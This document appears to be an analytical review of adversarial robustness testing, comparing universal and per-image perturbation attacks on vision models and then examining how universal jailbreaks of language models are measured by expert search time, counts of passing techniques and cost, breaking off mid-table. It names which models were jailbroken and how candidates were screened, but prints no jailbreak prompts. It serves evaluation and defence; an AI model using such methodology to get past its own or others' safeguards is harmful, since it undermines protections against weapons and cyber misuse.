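| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 53.3% |
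| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 29.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% |

Models with the same encoder differed by 24 to 36 points, so a result for the encoder alone doesn't show how badly the whole system will do. Resizing may explain part of the difference between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, because Huang and colleagues enlarged the perturbation from 224 by 224 pixels to 364 by 364 for BLIP2 and to 448 by 448 for MiniGPT-4.

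Two encoders with adversarial training resisted the attack much better, with average losses of 13.4% and 6.6%, even though their training had covered changes of only 2/255. But Huang and colleagues had built the perturbations on other encoders, so a direct attack might do more damage. Losses also varied with the type of budget. Perturbations with a penalty on their ℓ2 size caused losses of 58.3% and 27.0%, and a patch that could replace part of the picture caused losses of about 96% on both. These attacks had no fixed size limit, so we can't tell from the figures which type is most dangerous at equal strength, but they do show that resistance to small changes in every pixel may not protect a model from large changes in a few.

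### Different pictures for building and testing

A search chooses the perturbation that works best on the pictures used to build it. The 2017 perturbations worked almost as well on new pictures, but those also came from ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that they would work equally well on medical scans or satellite photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed four phone photographs on which their perturbation fooled the model, but four are too few to estimate a fooling ratio.

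Results for C-PGC, one of the earlier attacks on CLIP that Huang and colleagues tested, help to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the surrogate. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over the nine encoders:

| Surrogate | Built from Flickr pictures | Built from MSCOCO pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 24.3% | 24.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 50.0% |

Changing the surrogate made a difference of about 26 points, compared with less than two for changing the pictures. But both picture sets contain everyday photographs, so this is a mild test of changing the data.

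Huang and colleagues also built their own perturbation from MSCOCO instead of ImageNet, using the pool of 16. The average loss fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. They conclude that transfer doesn't depend on which images are used to build the perturbation. That is slightly too strong, since the loss fell on all eight test sets, and by 9.5 points on one of them.

The perturbation built from ImageNet did slightly more damage even when the task was to match MSCOCO's own pictures with their captions, with a loss of 63.7% compared with 61.9%. A mismatch between the pictures used to build the perturbation and those used to test it therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. ImageNet may be a better source of pictures for building perturbations, perhaps because it is larger.

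The choice of test pictures had a much bigger effect. The ImageNet perturbation caused an average loss of 56.0% on ImageNet, 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% on STL-10. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each have ten classes and share nine of them, so the number of labels can't explain the difference between them. STL-10's pictures have a higher resolution, 96 by 96 pixels instead of 32 by 32, and their finer detail may make the perturbation less effective.

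The list of possible labels also affects the comparison. Under an X-Transfer perturbation, one encoder classified 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures as "ray", but its most common label on ImageNet, "jay", accounted for only 18.0% of pictures.

The mix of classes in a test set can change the fooling ratio even when the perturbation's success rate on each class stays the same. Suppose a perturbation fools a model on 30% of animal images and 90% of vehicle images. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the fooling ratio is 60%. On street-camera images with nine vehicles for every animal, it is 84%. If testers publish the ratio for each class, others can calculate the overall ratio for their own mix.

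To find out whether a low fooling ratio comes from the pictures used to build the perturbation or the pictures used to test it, a tester can build one perturbation from each of two sets and test both on new pictures from both sets. Suppose a perturbation built from ImageNet pictures has a fooling ratio of 40% on medical scans. If one built from scans reaches 85% on other scans, the ImageNet pictures were poorly suited to finding the model's weakness on scans. The 85% is then the better estimate of the worst case, and the 40% is an estimate of what an attacker without any scans could achieve with the same search method. If the perturbation built from scans also reaches only 40%, the model may be harder to fool on scans.

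## Do universal and per-instance tests agree about which models are robust?

Someone choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is more robust. A universal test could show this even if its scores were too optimistic, as long as it ranked models the same way as a per-instance test. The inequality between the two success rates doesn't guarantee that the rankings match, because it compares two attacks on one model. If a single perturbation fools model A on 20% of pictures and model B on 40%, per-instance attacks could still fool A on 90% and B on 50%.

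### Networks trained against different attacks

Shafahi and colleagues trained copies of one CIFAR-10 network against different attacks, then tested each copy against both universal and per-instance attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. They tried several rules for updating the shared perturbation in universal adversarial training. One moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign, and another uses Adam, a common optimizer that adapts its step sizes.

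| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

The two tests rank different networks first. Universal training with sign updates scores 5.7 points higher than PGD training under universal attack, but 28.6 points lower under PGD attack. The two universally trained networks differ by 0.2 points under universal attack, which is within sampling error, but under PGD one is almost seven times as accurate as the other.

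Clean accuracy explains the reversal between the top two networks. The universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.2 points and that of the network trained with sign updates by 1.7, so if we rank the two by accuracy loss, the PGD-trained network ranks higher in both tests. The half-point difference is too small to mean much. At this budget the universal attack barely affects either network, so the comparison is mostly between their clean accuracies.

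Per-instance attacks computed on a surrogate network rank the models in the same misleading order. When Shafahi and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on the undefended network and applied them to the others, the network with universal training had 90.0% accuracy and the one with PGD training had 84.1%.

Per-instance tests can also disagree with each other. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Shafahi and colleagues give full results for five networks: the first four in the table and one trained with R-FGSM. Across these five, the correlation with PGD, the strong per-instance attack, is 0.78 for the universal test and −0.22 for FGSM, the weak one. The universal test therefore predicted the PGD ranking much better than FGSM did, probably because gradient masking distorted the FGSM results.

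On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues ran only the universal test. Universal training raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under universal attack from 7.2% to 74.4% at a budget of 10. No ImageNet model at the time could resist per-instance attacks of that size, so the model would have scored near zero on a per-instance test with or without universal training. The universal test distinguishes the two versions, although a per-instance test at a smaller budget might too.

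### Adding patterns and erasing them

Mummadi and colleagues found a reversal that clean accuracy can't explain. They used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, and measured the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which an attack succeeds, so a larger value means a more robust network. In the targeted test, the attacker tries to make the network output the label map of one particular street scene, whatever the input image. The attack succeeds when 95% of pixels match that map.

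One study compared ordinary adversarial training with shared adversarial training, which uses the same perturbation for five images at a time. The researchers chose settings that gave both networks about the same mean intersection over union on clean images, roughly 45%, compared with 49.3% before adversarial training.

| Training | Per-instance, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
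|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial, per-instance | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Adversarial, shared by five pictures | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Both defences improve on having no defence in every column, but the universal and per-instance tests rank them differently. Compared with the other defence, shared training nearly doubles the budget a universal attacker needs but roughly halves the budget a per-instance attacker needs.

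Mummadi and colleagues suggest a reason. A per-instance perturbation can add features of the target scene and also erase features of the real one, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can't erase edges whose positions vary and has to add stronger features of the target instead. Shared training therefore mostly exposes the network to added features, and the network doesn't learn to cope with erased ones.

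The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of training differed in more than sharing. The shared perturbations had a budget of 30, compared with 8 for the per-instance ones, and attacked pictures made up 70% of the training loss rather than 50%. These differences may account for part of the reversal. The universal results also rest on only 16 test pictures, and every figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

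Mummadi and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers only with universal attacks. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget needed to make an undefended network mislabel 75% of pictures was 14.9. Shared adversarial training raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 with a drop in clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training reached budgets only about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, shared training raised the budget from 8.4 to 25.6, and clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

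The 75% threshold includes mistakes that the network makes without any attack, which favors accurate networks. The attacker has to add 53 percentage points of error to the undefended ImageNet network, which mislabels 22% of clean pictures, but only 32 to one of the defended networks, which mislabels 43%. The results also don't rise steadily with the training budget. With one setting of ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, networks trained at budgets of 6, 10 and 22 withstood universal attacks up to 23.9, 13.9 and 29.4. A difference of a few levels between two networks may therefore be due more to the search than to the networks.

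### Old perturbations and new ones

In the 2017 fine-tuning experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and added one of them, chosen at random and scaled to suit the picture, to about half of the training pictures. After five more passes through the training set, a newly computed perturbation had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network, with ten new perturbations and five more passes, the ratio rose to 80.0%. No further round brought the ratio below 76.2%.

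Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, also alternated attack and retraining, for 20 rounds, on a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. In each round they trained a generator of universal perturbations, then retrained the network on images attacked with its output. After every retraining, the network labelled nearly all of those attacked images correctly, but each new generator fooled it again. The success of new attacks fell by 25% over the 20 rounds and levelled off. A tester who reused the latest perturbations after any of the retrainings would have judged the network almost immune.

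Mummadi and colleagues think defences of this kind fail because the network overfits to a fixed collection of perturbations. Their method computes new perturbations for every batch. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it made the network more robust than the 2017 procedure did at the same clean accuracy, and it took 189 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3,118.

A white-box per-instance test avoids the problem because it computes each perturbation on the network under test. A universal test needs a new search for every defended model, and another after any retraining. Neither of these fine-tuning experiments included a per-instance attack, so they can't show whether the retrained networks would also have ranked higher on a per-instance test.

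### Eight versions of ResNet-50

Defended networks are unusual because their designers trained them to pass one of the tests. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight ResNet-50 networks that nobody had trained to resist attacks, testing them all on ImageNet. Seven first learned from pictures without labels (self-supervised learning), and the eighth learned from labelled pictures in the usual way.

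The paper's main text concentrates on averages and percentage drops, but the *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* has separate results for 18 per-instance attacks and 16 universal ones. This table gives the average accuracy under each kind, with ranks in brackets:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Per-instance attacks | Universal attacks |
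|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% (1) | 47.8% (1) |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% (2) | 40.2% (5) |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% (3) | 41.3% (4) |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% (4) | 45.8% (2) |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% (5) | 38.0% (7) |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% (6) | 37.8% (8) |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% (7) | 41.9% (3) |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% (8) | 38.3% (6) |

MoCo v3 comes first in both columns, but DINO is third in one and seventh in the other. With n models and a difference of d between a model's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is:

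ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences here add up to 42, so ρ is 1 − 252/504, or 0.50. Ranking the networks by the percentage of clean accuracy they lose gives 0.57. Both figures suggest moderate agreement, but the evidence is weak because two unrelated rankings of eight models would have a correlation of at least 0.50, positive or negative, about one time in five.

The averages also combine very different attacks. One per-instance attack changes a single pixel and does almost nothing, while another reduces every network to 0%. The attacks have no common budget either: the ℓ∞ versions of PGD use 0.25 or 1, far below the usual universal budget of 10. Comparing individual attacks gives a less reassuring picture:

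| Attacks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PGD (budget 0.25, 40 steps) and the 2017 universal algorithm | −0.06 |
| PGD and FG-UAP | 0.26 |
| PGD and Square, another per-instance attack | 0.73 |
| The 2017 universal algorithm and FG-UAP | −0.19 |

PGD and Square rank the networks fairly similarly, although Square uses random search instead of gradients. The rankings from the two universal attacks don't match at all. SimCLR, for example, is second-best under the 2017 algorithm and worst under FG-UAP, which leaves every network with less than 5% accuracy. So when a universal test gives a different ranking from PGD, the cause may be the choice of universal attack, as it was when newer attacks reversed the order of VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

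The two kinds of test can also rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them. Çağatan and colleagues tested three successive versions of the MoCo training method, and each version had higher average accuracy than the one before under both universal and per-instance attacks. From the first version to the second, average accuracy rose from 13.9% to 41.2% under universal attack, but from 20.6% to 24.6% under per-instance attack. From the second to the third, it rose more under per-instance attack, by 9.5 points compared with 6.7. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first universal-attack gain to an extra nonlinear layer used during training, though the second version also introduced stronger changes to the training images.

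One of their results suggests that universal attacks measure a lasting property of a model. They fine-tuned the eight networks for other recognition tasks, such as identifying aircraft or flowers, and checked whether the networks that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet still lost the most afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.88 for universal attacks and 0.12 for per-instance attacks. When they instead froze each network and trained only a new final layer, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.79.

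They conclude that fine-tuning can change a network's weakness to per-instance attacks but leaves its weakness to universal attacks largely in place. If so, a universal test on the original network would predict how its fine-tuned versions rank better than a per-instance test would. But with eight networks, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which overlaps the interval for 0.88. These correlations also compare one task with another under the same kind of attack, so they don't measure agreement between universal and per-instance attacks.

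### Transformers, convolutions and MLP-Mixer

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) mainly concludes that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, the older design that includes VGG and ResNet. It reports that several other groups reached the same conclusion at around the same time. The paper adds universal attacks to the comparison and finds that MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers, is particularly vulnerable to them. MLP-Mixer's rank may therefore depend on whether the tester uses universal or per-instance attacks.

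Çağatan and colleagues found that the effect of the architecture depends on how the network learned. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size under two training methods:

| Training method | Network | Per-instance attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| DINO | Transformer | 37.8% | 46.1% |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 34.0% | 47.8% |
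| MoCo v3 | Transformer | 30.4% | 26.3% |

The transformer does better with DINO and worse with MoCo v3 under both kinds of attack. With MoCo v3, the difference is about 4 points under per-instance attack and 21 under universal attack.

Some of that difference may come from the attacks themselves. Researchers designed many of the universal attacks for convolutional networks, and Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt some of them. Fast Feature Fool lowered the accuracy of these two transformers by less than one percentage point, but cut that of the two ResNets to between 16% and 59%. The singular-vector attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets had the opposite effect, leaving both ResNets at about 68% and both transformers at exactly 0.10%, the score of a network that gives every ImageNet picture the same label. That score could mean that the attack succeeded completely or that the code has a fault.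 Either way, an average over universal attacks partly measures how well each attack suits the architecture.

### A detector of AI-generated images

A recent paper, *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, compares universal and per-instance attacks on a system that people might want to fool. The detector combines a CLIP image encoder with a final layer trained to separate photographs from pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255 and could alter only a band covering 22% of the picture's height, where a meme might have its caption. The researchers optimized both to survive resizing, compression and screenshots.

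| Attack | Fakes passed as real | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 0.996 |
| One universal perturbation | 34.5% | 0.923 |
| A perturbation for each image | 78.0% | 0.705 |

AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random photograph, so guessing would give 0.5. Both tests use the same budget, band and detector, so this comparison avoids most of the confounds in the others. The universal attack raised the share of undetected fakes by 29 percentage points, and the per-image attack raised it by 72.5.

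The paper gives the detector's overall accuracy under per-image attack as 88.5%, which doesn't fit its other figures. It describes the dataset as balanced, and if half the pictures are fakes and 78% of those pass as real, accuracy can't be higher than 61%. The detector's task may also have been easy, because the photographs came from STL-10 and the researchers enlarged them from 96 pixels wide to 224. The detector could have learned to spot the resulting blur instead of signs of AI generation, in which case both attacks would measure how easily it loses that cue.

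The study doesn't show whether the two tests would rank detectors in the same order, because it reports attack results only for the CLIP detector. A second detector, based on ResNet-18, was also trained, but the study gives no attack results for it.

### An experiment that could settle it

Çağatan and colleagues publish rank correlations between tasks, but not between kinds of attack. The correlations between kinds of attack calculated above cover only five or eight models, and answering the question reliably would take many more. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on 30 models would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, and 100 models would narrow it to about 0.3 to 0.6.

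The experimenter could start with the 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench and at least as many undefended ones, and should calculate the correlation separately within each group. Suppose there are ten defended and ten undefended models, and both tests rank every defended model above every undefended one but order the models within each group at random. The overall correlation would be about 0.75, yet the universal test would be useless for choosing between two defended models. This effect probably accounts for some of the 0.78 correlation in Shafahi and colleagues' results.

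The experimenter should run both kinds of attack on the same pictures and count only those that the model labels correctly before the attack. They should find the smallest budget at which each kind of attack overturns half of the correct answers, instead of fixing one budget. They should run several universal attacks about five times each on every model and keep the strongest perturbation at each budget. AutoAttack would be enough for the per-instance test.

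The experimenter should also measure how well the model rankings from two universal attacks agree, and do the same for two per-instance attacks. If the rankings from two universal attacks have a correlation of only 0.6, then a correlation of 0.6 between universal and per-instance rankings wouldn't show that the two kinds of attack measure different things.

The universal tests would probably take less computation than the per-instance tests. Five runs of Shafahi and colleagues' search at each of five budgets would take 1.25 million image-gradients per model. AutoAttack on 1,000 pictures at five budgets could take up to 9.5 million, plus the forward passes for Square, one of its four attacks.

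## How is universality used to measure language models' safeguards?

Developers train language models like ChatGPT to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and often add filters that check the text going into and out of the model. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it works "across a range of malicious requests for a given model". As with a universal perturbation, the technique stays fixed while the inputs vary.

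In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies explains why his team at the Institute looks for universal jailbreaks. A serious misuser needs many exchanges with a model, so a recipe that keeps working matters much more than getting one toxic remark. If a project requires answers to 20 questions and each jailbreak takes an hour to find, using a universal jailbreak instead of a new one for each question cuts the search from 20 hours to one. Failed attempts are also risky, because some companies try to detect and ban malicious users.

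A model can be weak without having a universal jailbreak, just as an image network can resist every shared perturbation and still be fooled by perturbations made for individual images. If ten techniques each work on a different 10% of requests, an attacker who tries them in turn gets an answer to every request, in an average of 5.5 attempts.

### Effort instead of a budget

Image tests limit how far each pixel may change, but someone attempting a jailbreak can send any text the model accepts. If a model has learned the answer to a harmful question, some prompt will probably elicit it, and the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Testers therefore measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, in hours, dollars or attempts.

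Language models' answers also have no label to compare. A program can easily count how often "panda" becomes "bus", but deciding whether a text really answers a harmful request takes a grader, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The tester then sets a threshold, such as 75% of requests, above which a technique counts as universal. The result is often the number of techniques that pass, or the effort needed to find one, rather than a success rate.

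Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, without any jailbreak. In their main test, it answered none. When they collected 100 responses to each request, a grader found at least one successful response for half the requests. A tester should therefore also send each request without the attack, with as many attempts as the attack gets, just as an image test needs a comparison with random noise.

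### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, because they could use a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. The widely quoted "40-fold" increase comes from this comparison, since seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes.

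The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from one successful search on each of two systems, though the phrase suggests a general trend. If search times varied as randomly as the wait for a radioactive decay, then with one search per system, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times would run from roughly 1 to 1,600. Expert searches probably vary less than that, but two searches are too few to establish a rate of progress.

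The same team's other results vary just as widely. Davies says one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. He credits the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

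According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. The earlier seven-hour result came from a test that used biological requests, so the shorter time for cyber requests doesn't show that safeguards weakened.

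Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that testers may have help that a criminal lacks. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute non-public prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

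The experts also improve, and if they bring better tools to each new model, a constant search time could hide real progress in safeguards. With fooling ratios, by contrast, better attacks made the same image networks look more fragile over time. Automation makes hours even harder to interpret. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might start such a search in minutes and leave it to run for days. Developers also run automated searches. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

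### Counting the techniques that pass

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tests every model with the same set of attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. They ran all 1,500 on each model in July 2026, but started testing Gemini 3.1 Pro at the end of June.

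The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technically specific and half more general but plainly harmful. To save money, the researchers tested the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the candidate on 8 requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least 4.
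2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72, and call it universal if it succeeds on at least 75%, which is 54 requests.

A candidate that passes in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak for that model. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of random candidates that pass.

| Model | Random candidates that passed, of 1,000 | Expert-chosen candidates that passed, of 500 | Likely range for random candidates |
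|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% |

The ranges for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't overlap, so chance in which candidates were drawn doesn't explain the difference between the two models. These totals don't show how many domains each jailbreak works in, because a technique that passes in all five counts once, the same as a technique that passes in one. Most of the successful jailbreaks from the random draw worked in a single domain, while many more of the expert-chosen ones worked in three or more.

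A total can also hide opposite changes in different domains. On biological requests, ten expert-chosen candidate jailbreaks passed with Grok 4.3, and none did with its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### 74% fails and 76% passes

With 72 requests, a technique that succeeds on 55 (76.4%) is universal and one that succeeds on 53 (73.6%) isn't, though the two are almost equally useful to a misuser. If model A had 100 techniques that each worked on 74% of requests, and model B had 100 that each worked on 76%, the count of universal techniques would be 0 for model A, the same as for a model that refused everything, and 100 for model B.

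Chance matters near the threshold as well. The standard error of a 75% success rate on 72 requests is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 72) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percentage points

A technique with a true success rate of 74% would reach 54 successes almost half the time, and one with a true success rate of 76% would do so a little under two-thirds of the time. Publishing the full distribution of success rates would solve both problems, because readers could then apply their own threshold.

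The right threshold depends on what the attacker needs. If a plan requires 20 correct answers and a technique has an independent 75% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 20 on the first try is 0.3%. With a 95% success rate, it is 36%. But the attacker can ask again or fill gaps from other sources, so a 75% success rate may be good enough.

A rate of 75% also doesn't show which requests succeed. A technique could reach the 54 successes needed to pass FAR.AI's test by working on all 36 general requests and only 18 of the 36 technical ones.

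### How grading errors move the threshold

Timm and colleagues used a language model to score whether each response complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check these scores, members of their team labelled 600 responses by hand. The automated grader matched their labels on 89.0% of the responses. It wrongly labelled 2.3% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks.

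Such errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If a technique truly succeeds on a share s of requests, and the grader misses a share m of successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the expected measured rate is:

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

With the grader's overall error rates, a technique's true success rate, s, would have to be about 98% for its expected measured rate to reach 75%. In cyber, where the grader missed 11.4% of successes and counted no failures as successes, a true rate of about 85% would be enough. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even a technique that worked every time would have an expected measured rate of only 67%. It would reach 75% (54 out of 72) about one time in twelve.

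This calculation assumes that the grader's misses are spread evenly over techniques, which is probably false, since ten candidates passed in biology with Grok 4.3. But random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models in the table, and the grader may be part of the reason.

Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models. The grader missed similar shares of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports their argument for those two models. A second check found no real jailbreaks among the 200 hand-labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the sample can't show how often the grader misses successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Still, grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference between 385 and 0.

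### What zero out of 1,000 allows

If a share p of all such random candidates were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be:

(1 − p)^1,000

If p were 0.1%, the chance of finding no universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 candidates would be 37%, and if p were 0.4%, it would be 1.8%. The result therefore makes rates above about 0.4% implausible but does not rule out lower ones. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the candidates were representative of these combinations, a rate of 0.4% would mean more than 400,000 universal jailbreaks.

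The 0.4% limit also applies only to candidates of the same kind as those sampled. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider powerful but too expensive to run on this scale. Their sample therefore doesn't show how often adaptive attacks succeed.

GPT-5.5 was among the older models that Timm and colleagues tested, and none of their 1,500 candidates passed on it in any domain. Yet the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal cyber jailbreak for it in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the Institute's test, so the two groups may not have attacked identical systems. The Decoder reports that the Institute could not verify the final configuration.

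The newer GPT-5.6 models had similarly mixed results. According to Penligent, a security software vendor, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 says that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks it received, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with this, since it shows that the model, unlike Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, resists a large set of common attacks.

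OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and reports that it responds more safely than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, including some written by human attackers. FAR.AI's July test instead compares models from different companies.

### Dollars per jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The simplest estimate is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. With random candidates, this is about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

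An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten near-copies of a single idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas. The researchers therefore built a second estimate, which is roughly the product of three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on up to 103 requests, enough to tell a true rate of 85% from one of 75% with the usual limits on statistical error. FAR.AI's final stage uses only 72 requests per domain, so its published count includes some techniques that this attacker would reject. The estimate also rises if the successful candidates share many techniques.

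| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain. That is more than a hundred times the estimate for the models that are cheapest to attack, but the figure depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. When no candidate passes, the formula uses about three successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the researchers had tested 2,000 candidates without success, the estimated minimum cost would have roughly doubled, even though the models would have been no safer.

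The two methods can identify different domains as a model's weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24. That figure seems to be the simple average. In the table, though, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search found anything.

The order of the models is more stable than the dollar figures. An attacker who skips the first screening and tests every candidate on 103 requests would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about $3,300 instead of $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues varied the main settings of the formula, and Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break each time. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

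### Expert guidance

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Grok 4.5 therefore looks 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro under random search but only 1.7 times with expert guidance. In image tests, too, a stronger search can shrink the gap between two networks.

To see whether the expert had found different weaknesses, Timm and colleagues compared average success rates for the two models in each of the five domains. Across these ten combinations, the success rates of random and expert-chosen candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers conclude that expertise mostly makes attacks on the same weak points more effective. If so, a developer could use a low-effort random test to find which domains need work, even though the test greatly understates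 how many attacks would succeed there.

With ten combinations, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.98. The ten aren't independent, because they come from only two models. Both sets of candidates also use the same stock of techniques, so high agreement between them is less surprising than it would be between, say, FAR.AI's random search and the UK AI Security Institute's experts. The expert-chosen set reflects the skill of one person, who didn't tailor it to any model or domain.

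### Why published success rates are hard to compare

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute each apply one method to many models. Most published results on jailbreaks come from separate groups with their own graders, requests and limits on attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by running eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each, and grading the results in three ways. The simplest grader counts any response without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model that follows written criteria. The table shows average success rates over the three models, including two attacks on which the graders disagreed sharply:

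| Grader | Attack A | Attack B | All eight attacks |
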